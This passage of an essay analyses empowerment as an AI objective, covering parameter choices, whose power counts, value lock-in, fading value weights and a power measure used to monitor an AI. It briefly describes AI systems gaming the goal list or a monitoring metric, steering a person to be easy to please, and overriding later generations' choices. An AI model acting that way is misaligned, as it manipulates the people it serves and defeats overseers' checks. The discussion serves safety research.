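Anyone who builds an AI to empower people has to specify how to measure power, how far ahead the AI looks and whose power counts. Heitzig and Potham's design needs a list of possible goals, a list of people and seven numerical settings, which cover patience, reliability, inequality, uncertainty and how hard the AI pushes for a high score. Seven numbers are much easier to write down than everything people value, but each one affects every decision the AI makes.

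The choice of measure matters even among sensible ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared channel capacity, goal-attainment power and a third measure, how much events reveal about which goal a person was pursuing. In small random environments, the scores tended to rise and fall together, but they agreed on the best situation only about half the time, even though the researchers had excluded cases where they knew the measures would disagree. They don't claim that any of the three is a safe goal for an AI by itself, and they say that an AI scored on reaching goals can game the choice of which goals are on its list. Jobst Heitzig, one of the three researchers, helped design goal-attainment power, so this caution doesn't come only from critics.

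Choosing the time horizon is another judgement about values, since it affects when the AI will let people spend what they have. One of Cannell's commenters suggests this cutoff might have to adjust itself, but doubts this would be easy to design.

The list of people to empower may be the most dangerous part to get wrong. If slave owners had built an AI in 1776 to empower everyone they regarded as a full person, it would have helped them keep their slaves, because owning slaves gave them more options. If the list had included the people they enslaved, the same goal would have given the AI a strong reason to free them. The worst moral errors of that time were largely about who counted as a full person, and an empowerment goal doesn't correct them.

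Cannell calls empowerment "the only value that is timeless", because it serves every final goal. If he is wrong, his confidence could lead to lock-in. Suppose people in 2200 decide, after decades of argument, to give up a dangerous technology for good and leave half the planet to other species. An AI devoted to human power would count both decisions as losses and might try to keep them reversible. It would hold later generations to the 2020s view that people should always want more options.

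Supporters can accept all this and still argue that empowerment leaves people more options than the alternatives do. An AI that is wrong about the woman's faith may send fifteen years of her donations to a church she has left. An AI that aims at her empowerment but has the wrong discount factor may leave her with somewhat more or less money than is best for her, but she can still spend it on a pilgrimage or on adopting a child. Cannell thinks the AI might eventually conclude that the most empowering thing it could do was to hand over all its computing resources, and that it no longer had a reason to exist.

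This defence is strong for people on the list, provided the AI lets them use their power. It doesn't help anyone left off the list, and it depends on the AI judging that people would have more power without it in charge. Cannell himself warns that such an AI might first influence the design of posthumans in ways that people today would dislike.

### Letting knowledge fade

An AI could combine the two approaches by weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, the middle ground that Heitzig and Potham suggest but haven't tested. It would then calculate

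power = log₂ (sum over all goals of weight × C^ζ)

where C is her chance of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If all the weights are equal, the AI simply empowers her. If one goal has all the weight, the AI is an ordinary assistant pursuing that goal. The AI would learn the weights from her behaviour, and could also gradually unlearn them. Designers could move it towards pure assistance by making it learn faster, or towards pure empowerment by making it unlearn faster.

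In the example of the ten lives, suppose the village starts with a weight of 90%, and each year without new evidence the AI moves every weight part of the way back towards 10%. For decisions about the near future, it should secure the village. Beyond a certain point, the village's weight falls below 36% and the five options become the better choice:

| How far the weights move back each year | When the five options become better |
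|---|---|
| 1% | after about 113 years |
| 5% | after about 22 years |
| 20% | after about 5 years |

Cannell's mixture leaves open where the short-term model of values should end and empowerment begin. Fading weights allow a different boundary for each value. The weight on the woman's taste in restaurants might fade within a few years, while the weight on her wish not to be in pain might hardly fade. If the values that differ most from power are the least stable, as Cannell claims, the evidence will support fading their weights fastest. If her love for her friends proves stable, the AI can go on protecting it for decades, whether or not it brings her power.

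The rates measure how likely a value is to change, not whether the person would welcome the change. Learned weights can also bring back the AI's incentive to make her easy to please, if it scores future years by the weights it expects to have then. Fixed, equal weights would avoid this because her actual wishes wouldn't affect them.

A more modest combination would use a measure of power to monitor the AI, but not as the AI's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive such a measure from two numbers that a company could estimate from its records: how often users achieve their goals, and how often they would by chance. If users succeed 60% of the time and chance would give 10%, the measure is 1.08 bits. If their success rate fell to 30%, it would drop to 0.22 bits, and people could investigate before the AI did more damage. An AI that wasn't trying to raise this number would have less reason to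 game it. But the measure could miss a gradual loss of freedom. If the woman stopped trying to do things that the AI had put out of her reach, her success rate would stay high.
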